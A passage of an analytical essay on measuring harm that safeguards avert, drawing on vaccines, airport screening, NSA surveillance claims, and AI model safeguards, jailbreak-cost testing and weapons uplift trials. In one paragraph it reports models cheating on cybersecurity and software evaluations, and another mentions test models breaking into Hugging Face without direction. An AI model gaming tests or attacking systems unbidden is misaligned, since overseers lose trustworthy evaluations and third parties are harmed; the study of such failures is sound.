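Watson and colleagues got their lower figure by fitting the simulation to officially reported COVID-19 deaths. For the higher one, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, which also include people who died without being tested. The choice of death records alone changed the estimate by more than 5 million.

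The two estimates differ by more than the headline figures suggest, because Ioannidis and colleagues covered a longer period. They attributed 57% of the averted deaths to the period when Omicron was dominant, which began only as the year Watson studied was ending. That leaves about 1.1 million averted deaths for the earlier period, compared with at least 14.4 million in Watson's estimate.

Leaving out protection for other people explains only part of the gap between the estimates, since that protection accounted for about 4.3 million of Watson's 19.8 million. The rest comes mainly from different assumptions about how many more people would have caught the virus without vaccines and how deadly it would have been. Watson and colleagues assumed that people would have mixed as much without vaccines as they did in 2021. Many would probably have stayed at home as deaths rose, so this assumption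 pushes the estimate up. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed lower death rates and less effective vaccines, which pushes theirs down.

Both teams found that the vaccines saved millions of lives, but those totals aren't enough to decide who should have to get vaccinated. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that people aged 60 or over accounted for 90% of the lives saved, and children and teenagers for only about 0.01%. By those estimates, the case for vaccinating a grandparent is much stronger than the case for requiring a student to get vaccinated.

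### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Researchers had far better evidence about COVID-19 vaccines than anybody has about AI safeguards. Randomised trials had measured how well the vaccines prevented illness, and health agencies were counting cases and deaths every day. Even so, estimates of the lives saved in the first year differed more than tenfold. An AI company that offers one precise figure for the attacks it has prevented therefore deserves a lot of suspicion.

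A vaccine also protects the person who puts up with its side effects. The CDC estimates that two doses of MMR are 97% effective against measles, so a parent who accepts a day of fever gets the child strong protection. A chemist whose question Claude refuses gets almost no benefit from the refusal. This difference should make vaccination easier to defend than an AI classifier, and support for classifiers could be weaker even if their benefits were just as visible.

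Another difference is that each family that refuses vaccination adds to the risk, and a small minority can bring measles back. An ordinary user who switches from Claude to a model with fewer restrictions doesn't make a biological attack any more likely. The danger comes from the few people who want to carry one out, and they can look for a way around the safeguard. Viruses evolve, but these people can adapt deliberately, by studying a company's announcements or rewording a request after a refusal. A test of an AI safeguard may be out of date as soon as somebody publishes a new jailbreak, while a vaccine trial can give a useful estimate for years.

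The recovery phase of the cycle, when support returns, may be the hardest to reproduce with AI safeguards. When measles returned, doctors recognised it, laboratories confirmed it, and health departments could check whether patients had been vaccinated. If a company drops a safeguard and fraud or hacking increases, people may never connect the increase with AI and so would have no reason to want the safeguard back.

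## Security theater and the case that the sceptics are right

A parent who doubts the measles vaccine and a passenger who doubts airport shoe checks can both argue that the rule is a nuisance and that nothing bad ever seems to happen. The parent is wrong, but the passenger may be right. Safeguards can lose support because their success hides the danger, but some deserve to lose it because they never did much.

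### Feeling safer and being safer

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, popularised the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) mentions office guards who check photo ID, although nobody has explained how that protects the building. Another example is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

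Frightened people want something done, so politicians often respond to the details of the last attack. Officials screen shoes after a shoe bomb and confiscate liquids after a liquid-explosives plot. Attackers can then choose another target or hiding place. Schneier suggested in his essay that attackers might hide explosives in a brassiere, and six weeks after he posted it, a man tried to blow up a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear.

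Schneier thinks the best defences are intelligence work, investigation and emergency response, which the public rarely sees. British police arrested the liquid bomb plotters in 2006 before they reached an airport, and Schneier argues that the police would have caught them whatever target or explosive they had chosen. Such work is hard to show on television and wins politicians few votes. If Schneier is right, invisible benefits weaken support for good safeguards and also encourage politicians to spend money on bad ones that people can see.

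*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) had earlier conceded that theater can be worth having. It describes electronic ankle bracelets that set off an alarm if somebody carries a newborn out of a maternity ward. Kidnappers had taken about 233 babies in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000, so the bracelets could prevent very few kidnappings. But they were cheap, and they let anxious parents relax while nurses took the baby away for tests. Schneier defends tamper-resistant medicine packaging in the same way. A poisoner can get through it with a syringe, but it brought people's fear closer to the tiny real risk.

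By this reasoning, security theater can help people who feel less safe than they are, but it does harm when it gives them a false sense of safety. This defence of theater works poorly for many AI safeguards because they annoy users instead of reassuring them, as when a student can't get an answer about mitochondria. A weak safeguard might still reassure officials, who could then see less need for a strong one.

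### The record of American airport screening

In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints at dozens of the country's busiest airports. *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (Schneier, 2015) quotes an ABC News report that they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The government reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints.

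Good Morning America's *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reports that John Pistole, a former TSA chief, had answered this kind of result by describing the testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the screeners would look for. Real attackers would know less and might succeed less often.

The next tests weakened that defence. John Roth, the department's inspector general, told senators that his office had completed another round in September 2015. The detailed results were secret, but according to Techdirt's *TSA*, he called them "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport, even though the testers had no special knowledge or training. A travel blog, One Mile at a Time, reported in *The TSA Is Improving, Only Failing ~80% Of Tests* that screeners failed 16 of 17 tests in July 2017 and about 80% of those in a later round.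 The lower failure rate might reflect better screening, but the testers may also have used easier methods.

These tests measured detection but not deterrence. A checkpoint that misses most hidden weapons may still deter an attacker who doesn't know how often it fails, and it catches careless people. The TSA found 6,678 firearms at checkpoints in 2024, mostly in the bags of passengers who said they had forgotten about them. Still, if professionals can beat a safeguard 19 times out of 20, it depends heavily on attackers not knowing how weak it is or not trying to get past it.

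Airports started asking passengers to remove their shoes after Richard Reid tried to set off a shoe bomb on an American Airlines flight in December 2001, and the requirement became formal in 2006, according to Travel Weekly's *It's official*. Technology Liberation Front's *Schneier on Security Theater* (2006) quotes an article from that year in which Schneier wrote that removing shoes "has not made us any safer".

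The US government dropped the shoes-off rule in July 2025. Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025) reports that Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, said better technology and several layers of screening had made the rule unnecessary. Many other countries had already stopped asking passengers to remove their shoes. The rule may have been useful until screening improved, as Noem's explanation implies, or her explanation may have been a convenient way to abandon a rule that had never done much. Outsiders can't tell which is true without published tests of how well the old and new scanners find explosives in shoes.

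From 2013, passengers in the TSA's PreCheck programme could keep their shoes on, as critics sometimes point out. Membership costs about $78 for five years, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025), but members also pass a background check, so the exemption works like trusted access to an AI model. It makes sense if vetted passengers are less dangerous, and it doesn't prove that checking everybody else's shoes was pointless.

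The rule lasted in practice for more than 23 years, which is hard to explain with the theory that safeguards lose support when their benefits are invisible. Michigan Public calls it one of the most despised rules at American checkpoints, and any benefits it had were invisible. Officials' fear of blame better explains why it lasted.

### How much a quiet period proves

Supporters of a safeguard often cite the years without an attack. How strong that evidence is depends on how many attacks were likely without the safeguard.

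Suppose that, without a safeguard, a certain kind of attack would happen once every 20 years on average. The chance of a year with no attack would be about 95% with a useless safeguard and 100% with a perfect one. Supporters of the useless safeguard could cite a quiet year as evidence that it works, but the two chances are so close that a quiet year barely helps to distinguish between the safeguards.

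If attacks come independently at a steady average rate, the chance of having none is *e* raised to the power of minus the expected number, where *e* is about 2.718. Dividing the chance of a quiet period with a perfect safeguard by the chance with a useless one gives the strength of the evidence:

evidence for "it works" over "it does nothing" = 1 ÷ e^(−expected attacks) = e^(expected attacks)

The table's last column shows how sure someone should be after the quiet period if they first thought the two explanations equally likely.

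| Attacks expected without a safeguard | Quiet period | Expected number | Evidence for "it works" | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 20 years | 1 year | 0.05 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| One every 20 years | 10 years | 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| One a month | 1 month | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| One a month | 3 months | 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

For the rare attack, it would take 60 quiet years to produce evidence as strong as three quiet months produce for the common one.

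Few safeguards are perfect, and a quiet period is even weaker evidence that an imperfect one works. If a safeguard stops 80% of the rare attacks, ten quiet years favour "it works" over "it does nothing" by only 1.5 to 1. A single year in which one attack gets through favours "it does nothing" by nearly 5 to 1. One visible failure therefore counts for much more than a quiet decade, even when the safeguard stops most attacks.

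The calculation also assumes that people would notice the attacks. If investigators trace only one in ten cases of AI-assisted fraud to the model used, a month with no traced cases favours the hypothesis of no such fraud over that of one case a month by only 1.1 to 1.

A period without attacks can't show whether a safeguard works or nobody was trying to attack. Both explanations predict that nothing will happen, so the quiet favours neither, however long it lasts. Sceptics who cite the lack of attacks as proof that a danger was imaginary make the same mistake as supporters who cite it as proof that the safeguard worked. Evidence of failed attempts, arrests, or attacks in places without the safeguard can distinguish between the two explanations.

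### The claim about 54 terrorist plots

An agency that can't point to attacks it failed to stop may be tempted to count the ones it did stop. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried this in 2013, after former contractor Edward Snowden revealed two large surveillance programmes. One, under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, collected records of who Americans phoned and when. The other, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, collected the communications of foreigners abroad.

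Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says* covered the agency's defence of its surveillance programmes. The NSA's own wording was usually more careful than that headline. According to an official chart cited in *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence*, the programmes had "contributed to" the government's understanding of terrorism on 54 occasions and in many cases helped disrupt possible attacks. A contribution to understanding might be a useful phone number in an investigation that would have succeeded anyway. ProPublica's *How the NSA’s Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread* documents how intelligence officials and members of Congress turned this into a claim that the NSA had thwarted 54 attacks.

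The larger claim was useful while people believed it. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, repeated it on the House floor in July 2013, the month the House voted 217 to 205 against ending the bulk collection of phone records. Seven switched votes would have reversed the result, though nobody knows whether the claim persuaded that many members.

At a Senate hearing, Patrick Leahy told the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, that it was "plainly wrong" to say the agency's surveillance programmes had thwarted 54 plots. According to emptywheel's *The Scandal of Lying about “Thwarted” “Plots” Started 4 Years Ago*, Alexander backed away from the claim but still insisted that the phone records had been critical in two cases.

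In December, a review group appointed by President Obama concluded that the phone records were "not essential to preventing attacks". The Week's *Is the NSA's data snooping actually effective?* reports that the group thought investigators could have got the same information in time with ordinary court orders. The following month, a study of terrorism cases since 2001 by the New America Foundation, a think tank, found that the records had made no discernible difference to preventing attacks, according to Common Dreams (2014). The government's best example was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver whose crime was sending $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, not plotting an attack.

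The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. But it judged the other programme, Section 702 surveillance, valuable. SecurityWeek's *NSA Surveillance Led to 100 Arrests* reports that the board linked that programme to well over 100 arrests.

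The combined figure had given a programme with almost no results credit for the successes of one that had many. In the short run this probably protected the weak programme. Pew Research Center polls then found that approval of the NSA's data collection fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% in January 2014. New leaks kept appearing during those months, so the failed claim can't explain the whole drop. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 but renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024. Independent reviewers with access to the files seem to have helped the useful programme more than the figure of 54 did.

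AI companies face the same temptation when they report how much misuse they have stopped, and critics have questioned what their counts prove.

### When a warning doesn't come true

People may also stop believing in a danger after too many false alarms. Researchers can study this with weather warnings because a warning has no effect on the weather. If a tornado doesn't come, the alarm was false, however well people prepared.

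About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in places with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in false alarms, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. This suggests that people learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms.

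Other studies are less worrying. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter reported in 1998 that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether people in the Carolinas left their homes before Hurricane Fran. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, who thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were. The number of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether its residents took shelter.

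Forecasters may be able to limit the damage from false alarms by stating their uncertainty. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, volunteers decided whether to salt roads against ice. They trusted the advice somewhat less after many false alarms, but made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. Someone who was told the chance of ice was 30% has less reason to feel misled when none forms.

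Warnings about AI are harder to judge because, as with the ozone layer, people may act on them in time to change the outcome.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, an early language model, became the standard example of an exaggerated warning. In February 2019 the company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two outside researchers had already published a replica in August.

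OpenAI described the staged release as an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also wanted developers to work out how to publish more powerful models later. Nine months without visible misuse prove little, since a reader could hardly trace a spam message to GPT-2. But the delay can't have given much protection after the replica appeared. The critics were probably right about how dangerous GPT-2 itself was, but they won't necessarily be right about every later model.

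### The dispute over Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic said it had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities that the makers didn't know about. The company gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, so they could repair their software first, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing.

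Critics quickly called the warning marketing. *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’* (Small, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture", a term that usually means bending regulation to one's own advantage. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus compared the episode with the release of GPT-2. Several people who had worked on that release, including Dario Amodei, now ran Anthropic, and Marcus thought they were repeating an old routine of scaring people, attracting attention and then releasing the model.

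Schneier (2026) also called it "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, but he thought the people panicking were right about the problem, if not about its timing. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), his essay with David Lie, complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic hadn't disclosed how often the model reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist. A tool that raises thousands of false alarms needs skilled people to check them, so it would help an amateur attacker much less.

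Other experts were divided. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Peter Swire, a former White House adviser who teaches cybersecurity, told Scientific American (*What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*) that many cybersecurity professors saw roughly the progress they had expected. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity.

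The first substantial outside evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated company had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Martin compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

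Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at turning a known vulnerability into a working attack, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It was less clear that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 major organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 average, but Glasswing had also paid for far more searching than usual. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

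Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype. The evidence published so far supports Anthropic's claim about attacks better than its claim about finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reported that partners were repairing software much faster, and that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) replied that almost none of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's report had been fixed and that Anthropic still wouldn't release the details.

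Later events supported the people who had taken the warning seriously. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version completed all of the British institute's attack simulations. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face without a person directing them. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous abilities, calling this "the first true AI safety incident". These were another company's models, but unlike the April simulations, the attack was on a real target with real defences.

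Marcus argued in June that the world had not ended in the two months since the warning. Only a few dozen organisations had the model during that time, so we would expect no catastrophe whether the warning was exaggerated or the restriction worked. Marcus also wrote that anyone could now use Mythos, but the public got Fable 5, which is more restricted.

Some sceptics made a better argument by comparing Mythos with a model people could use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good at hacking as Mythos, and its release hadn't caused a catastrophe. But Epoch AI found that the comparison relied partly on an early version of Mythos and on tests that were too easy to show a difference between the models.

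A warning can be good marketing and still be true. Anthropic gained attention from this one, which is a reason to ask for outside tests of what the model can do.

### What outside tests show about AI safeguards

The airport testers checked safeguards by trying to get past them. Independent researchers test AI models the same way. Their results differ so much between developers that neither "AI safeguards work" nor "AI safeguards are theater" is accurate.

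*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, compared four leading models under the same conditions in July. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that reliably got dangerous help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one using its approach would cost more than $14,000. The safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300.

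FAR.AI warns that passing its tests doesn't certify a model as secure. It tested only some of the known attacks, and a skilled attacker who learns from each failure could do better than its automated tools. Amazon's researchers had found a way past part of Fable 5's safeguards in June. The two results are compatible, because FAR.AI was looking for methods that work on most harmful requests in a field, while Amazon's method worked on a narrow set.

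The British institute has found the same unevenness. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says that protection varies substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse. The AI Security Institute's own summary adds that safeguards are improving but people can still get around them.

These tests cover people misusing a model, not a model misbehaving on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's comparison, yet Axios reports that it tried to cheat in 12.6% of the British institute's cybersecurity tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* adds that METR caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way.

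When a safeguard fails tests like FAR.AI's, sceptics can reasonably say that it gives little protection, and better publicity about the danger won't help. The safeguard may still stop people who give up after one refusal, much as a checkpoint catches forgotten guns. But it won't stop somebody with a few hundred dollars and a serious plan, and officials who trust it will feel safer than they are. FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every weakness it found, so the developers could repair their safeguards instead of dropping them.

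The biology classifiers on Fable 5 are a different case. They held up in testing, but nobody knows how often anyone would use a model to attempt a biological attack. If such attempts happen once in several decades, we will learn almost nothing from the absence of attacks within the lifetime of any model. The lack of attacks is therefore not enough for sceptics to call the classifiers theater or for Anthropic to call them a success.

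A sceptic could still reasonably object to a safeguard. The danger may be too small to justify the friction, and break-even analysis can help assess whether it is. Misuse may also shift to models with weaker safeguards, cancelling much of the benefit.

Sceptics can also be right about part of a safeguard that works. If Anthropic's August tests of its retrained biology classifier were accurate, most of the blocks in June added hardly any safety, and the students who called them pointless were correct.

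## How harm that did not happen can be measured

Measuring how much harm a safeguard averted requires estimating what would have happened without it. A year with few incidents doesn't show this, and neither does a count of blocked requests. The most direct evidence would be what people did with the answers they asked for, but when a classifier blocks a request, the person gets no answer to use, so there is nothing to observe.

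### Why blocked requests have no outcomes

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because a decision selects which cases get an outcome, or "label", to learn from. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have returned to court, and a bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. If the bank refuses everybody from one town, its records will contain no bad loans there and no evidence that the policy was a mistake.

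When decision-makers disagree, researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened under a different decision. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of bail in New York City, where cases are assigned to judges more or less by chance and some judges release far more defendants than others. The records of defendants released by lenient judges showed roughly how some of the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that better predictions could have prevented up to a quarter of the crime committed by defendants awaiting trial, without jailing more people.

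An AI company usually runs the same classifier on everyone, so it has no equivalent of a lenient judge. But it can get similar evidence from a let-through test, in which it overrules the classifier in a small, random share of cases.

### How Stripe lets some suspected fraud through

Stripe, which processes online payments, needed such a test for its fraud detection. Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes how the company discovered this. Stripe trained a model to score each payment for fraud risk and blocked payments with high scores. A year later, it trained a new model the same way, and the new one was much worse. The main cause was that the old model had blocked the payments the new one needed to learn from. Fraudsters had also changed their behavior, but not enough to explain such a drop.

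Stripe solved this by letting through some of the payments it would otherwise have blocked and waiting to see whether the cardholders disputed them. Manapat illustrates the method with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the threshold for blocking. Stripe lets 5% of those through at random, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraud. Each stands for 20 payments like it, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold and went through. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and about one in five of the payments it flags is legitimate.

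Releasing every suspicious payment at the same rate is wasteful, because a payment that scores just above the threshold could easily be honest, while one with the highest score is almost certainly fraud. Stripe therefore releases a larger share of the doubtful payments and very few of the obvious frauds, and weights each released payment by 1 divided by its chance of release. This reduces losses but can make the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases only one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one it releases counts as 10,000. Stripe's first charts of the model's accuracy jumped around for this reason.

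The cases also have to be independent. A thief whose card Stripe declines may try it ten more times, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking a whole payment session together. An AI company would need a stricter rule and would have to select whole accounts for release instead of single requests. If it released each blocked request with a probability of 2%, a person who reworded the same request 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

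Stripe's *How we built it* reports that about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and that the company wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. Because these rates are equal, about half of Stripe's blocks would be mistakes even if it caught every fraud. The hypothetical AI classifier does far worse, with fewer than one correct block in a thousand, mostly because the misuse in that example is much rarer than fraud.

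### What 200 released requests can show

Suppose an AI company has blocked 10,000 requests for help with suspicious marketing emails, each from a different account. It then answers each one with a probability of 2%, so about 200 people get help. Over the next few months, the company learns that six of them used that help in a scam.

estimated harmful requests = 6 ÷ 0.02 = 300

standard error = √(6 × 0.98) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 120

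The standard error is the typical size of the error caused by chance. With so few scams, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 650. That range is wide, but it rules out any claim that most of the 10,000 blocks stopped a scammer. Releasing 10% of the requests would cut the standard error to about 50, but would also help about 30 scammers instead of six.

The estimate also depends on the company finding out about the scams. This is easier for Stripe, because cardholders complain when someone steals from them. An AI company would have to trace each scam email to its model. If it traced only half the scams, the real number of harmful requests would be about 600.

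Blocking 300 harmful requests wouldn't prevent 300 scams, because some of the blocked scammers will have written the email themselves or used another model. The company could estimate how many scams the block prevented by following the blocked accounts too. If 3% of the released users and 1.8% of the blocked ones ran a scam, the block prevented about 1.2 scams per 100 requests, or 120 in total. But with only 200 released users, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so measuring averted harm takes a much larger test than counting harmful requests does.

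A let-through test is defensible for spam and minor fraud because the losses are small, the company can compensate victims, and misuse is common enough for the test to find some. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through as a test. No such budget would be defensible for biological weapons, where one answer might contribute to the deaths of thousands of people who never agreed to the test.

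The company would also learn very little about weapons from the test. If three of 10,000 blocked biology requests came from people planning an attack, releasing a random 2% of the requests would miss all three 94% of the time, and the company would probably conclude that the blocks were pointless. The other 6% of the time, it would have helped an attacker.

For dangerous subjects, experts can read a random sample of blocked requests without answering them. This would show how many blocks were obvious mistakes. It wouldn't show what people would have done with an answer, and even an expert can't always tell whether a request came from a pharmacologist or a poisoner.

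### Staggered rollouts and less guarded models

A company can also estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents by introducing it in stages. Suppose it starts in ten countries and adds ten similar ones six months later. Over those six months, traced scams fall from 50 to 30 per million users in the first group and from 50 to 45 in the second. Scams in the first group would probably have fallen by five per million without the safeguard, so it probably prevented the other 15. Nobody has less protection than before, which makes this easier to justify than a let-through test.

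However, scammers may move their accounts to countries that don't have the safeguard yet, which would make it look more effective than it is. A staggered rollout also works only if the harm is common enough to count. If a company launches a new model and new safeguards on the same day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, it can't easily separate the effects of the two.

Comparing a guarded model with a less guarded one avoids the wait, but simply counting misuse on each would be misleading. Criminals presumably prefer the model that refuses less, so more crime there might only mean that they switched models. Comparing what the models can do is more informative. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds little risk if it offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, and that most evaluations still lack this comparison. The same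 comparison would show how much of a safeguard's benefit could be lost if criminals went elsewhere.

### Uplift trials in biology

For biological weapons, the best available evidence comes from uplift trials. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only the tools they would otherwise have, then compare how well the two groups do on a task that stands in for the dangerous one. They often switch off the model's safeguards, so the result shows how much danger a safeguard could remove. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies that people do better with AI, which the evidence doesn't always support.

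Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest trial, which compared two open-weight models. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

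Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish that, because it had no comparison group without a model. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The single high score also deserves attention because the danger in this field comes from the rare person who gets much further than everyone else, even though statisticians are usually wary of an average that depends on one person.

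*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, in which 527 non-experts planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet, another had an AI model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

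Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In biology, the experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of cases, but the plans as a whole didn't improve enough. The standard is strict, so failing to meet it doesn't mean the model was no help.

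The Amazon trial also came close to measuring the effect of safeguards, whereas most uplift trials measure only the danger. After finding the radiological problem, the developers trained the model against it and updated its content moderation system. They then repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. But nobody tried to carry out the plans, so even those that looked good on paper might have failed.

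*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial run by their nonprofit, Active Site. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no lab experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus, using harmless materials. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. One of the researchers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that they ran the trial because OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether this would help a novice do the lab work.

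Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. But the AI group got further in most intermediate steps and did somewhat better at growing cells. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single AI model.

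Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. It had only about a 36% chance of doing so. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Researchers also disagree about why AI didn't help more. One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, also blame the models. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and reanalysed the trial with researchers from the think tank RAND. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded.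 The lab notebooks showed that many of the 56 then used the wrong materials. Only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, not 21%.

The models in the trial had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. This is plausible but still a prediction, because better advice on one task may not help a novice complete all of them. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic lab skills, so inexperience offers little protection against them.

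Earlier trials were smaller or covered only planning. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude without safeguards scored much higher and made fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. In a 2024 lab pilot with eight people, Anthropic found no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. RAND found no significant difference between teams with and without AI in an earlier trial of attack planning, which used models from the summer of 2023.

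Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, criticise how little companies disclose about such trials. Anthropic had set one threshold for serious concern at five times the internet group's score. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which readers couldn't interpret without knowing the maximum score. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards, because the evidence couldn't rule out the danger. They also warn that even lab trials can overstate the risk, because participants get equipment that an attacker would have to find, or understate it, because an attacker may be more determined and have more than eight weeks.

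Together, these trials don't show whether uplift is rising or falling over time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing their estimates directly, because some trials measured written answers and others measured lab work. It also notes that uplift depends on the attacker. Experts may gain less from AI in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more for a group that already has a laboratory and trained staff. Trials with novices provide little evidence about such a group.

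### How other fields modelled the missing world

In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated what would have happened to the ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol. They assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals would have grown by 3% a year and used a model of the atmosphere to calculate the effects. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and summer sunlight in Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that the treaty would prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

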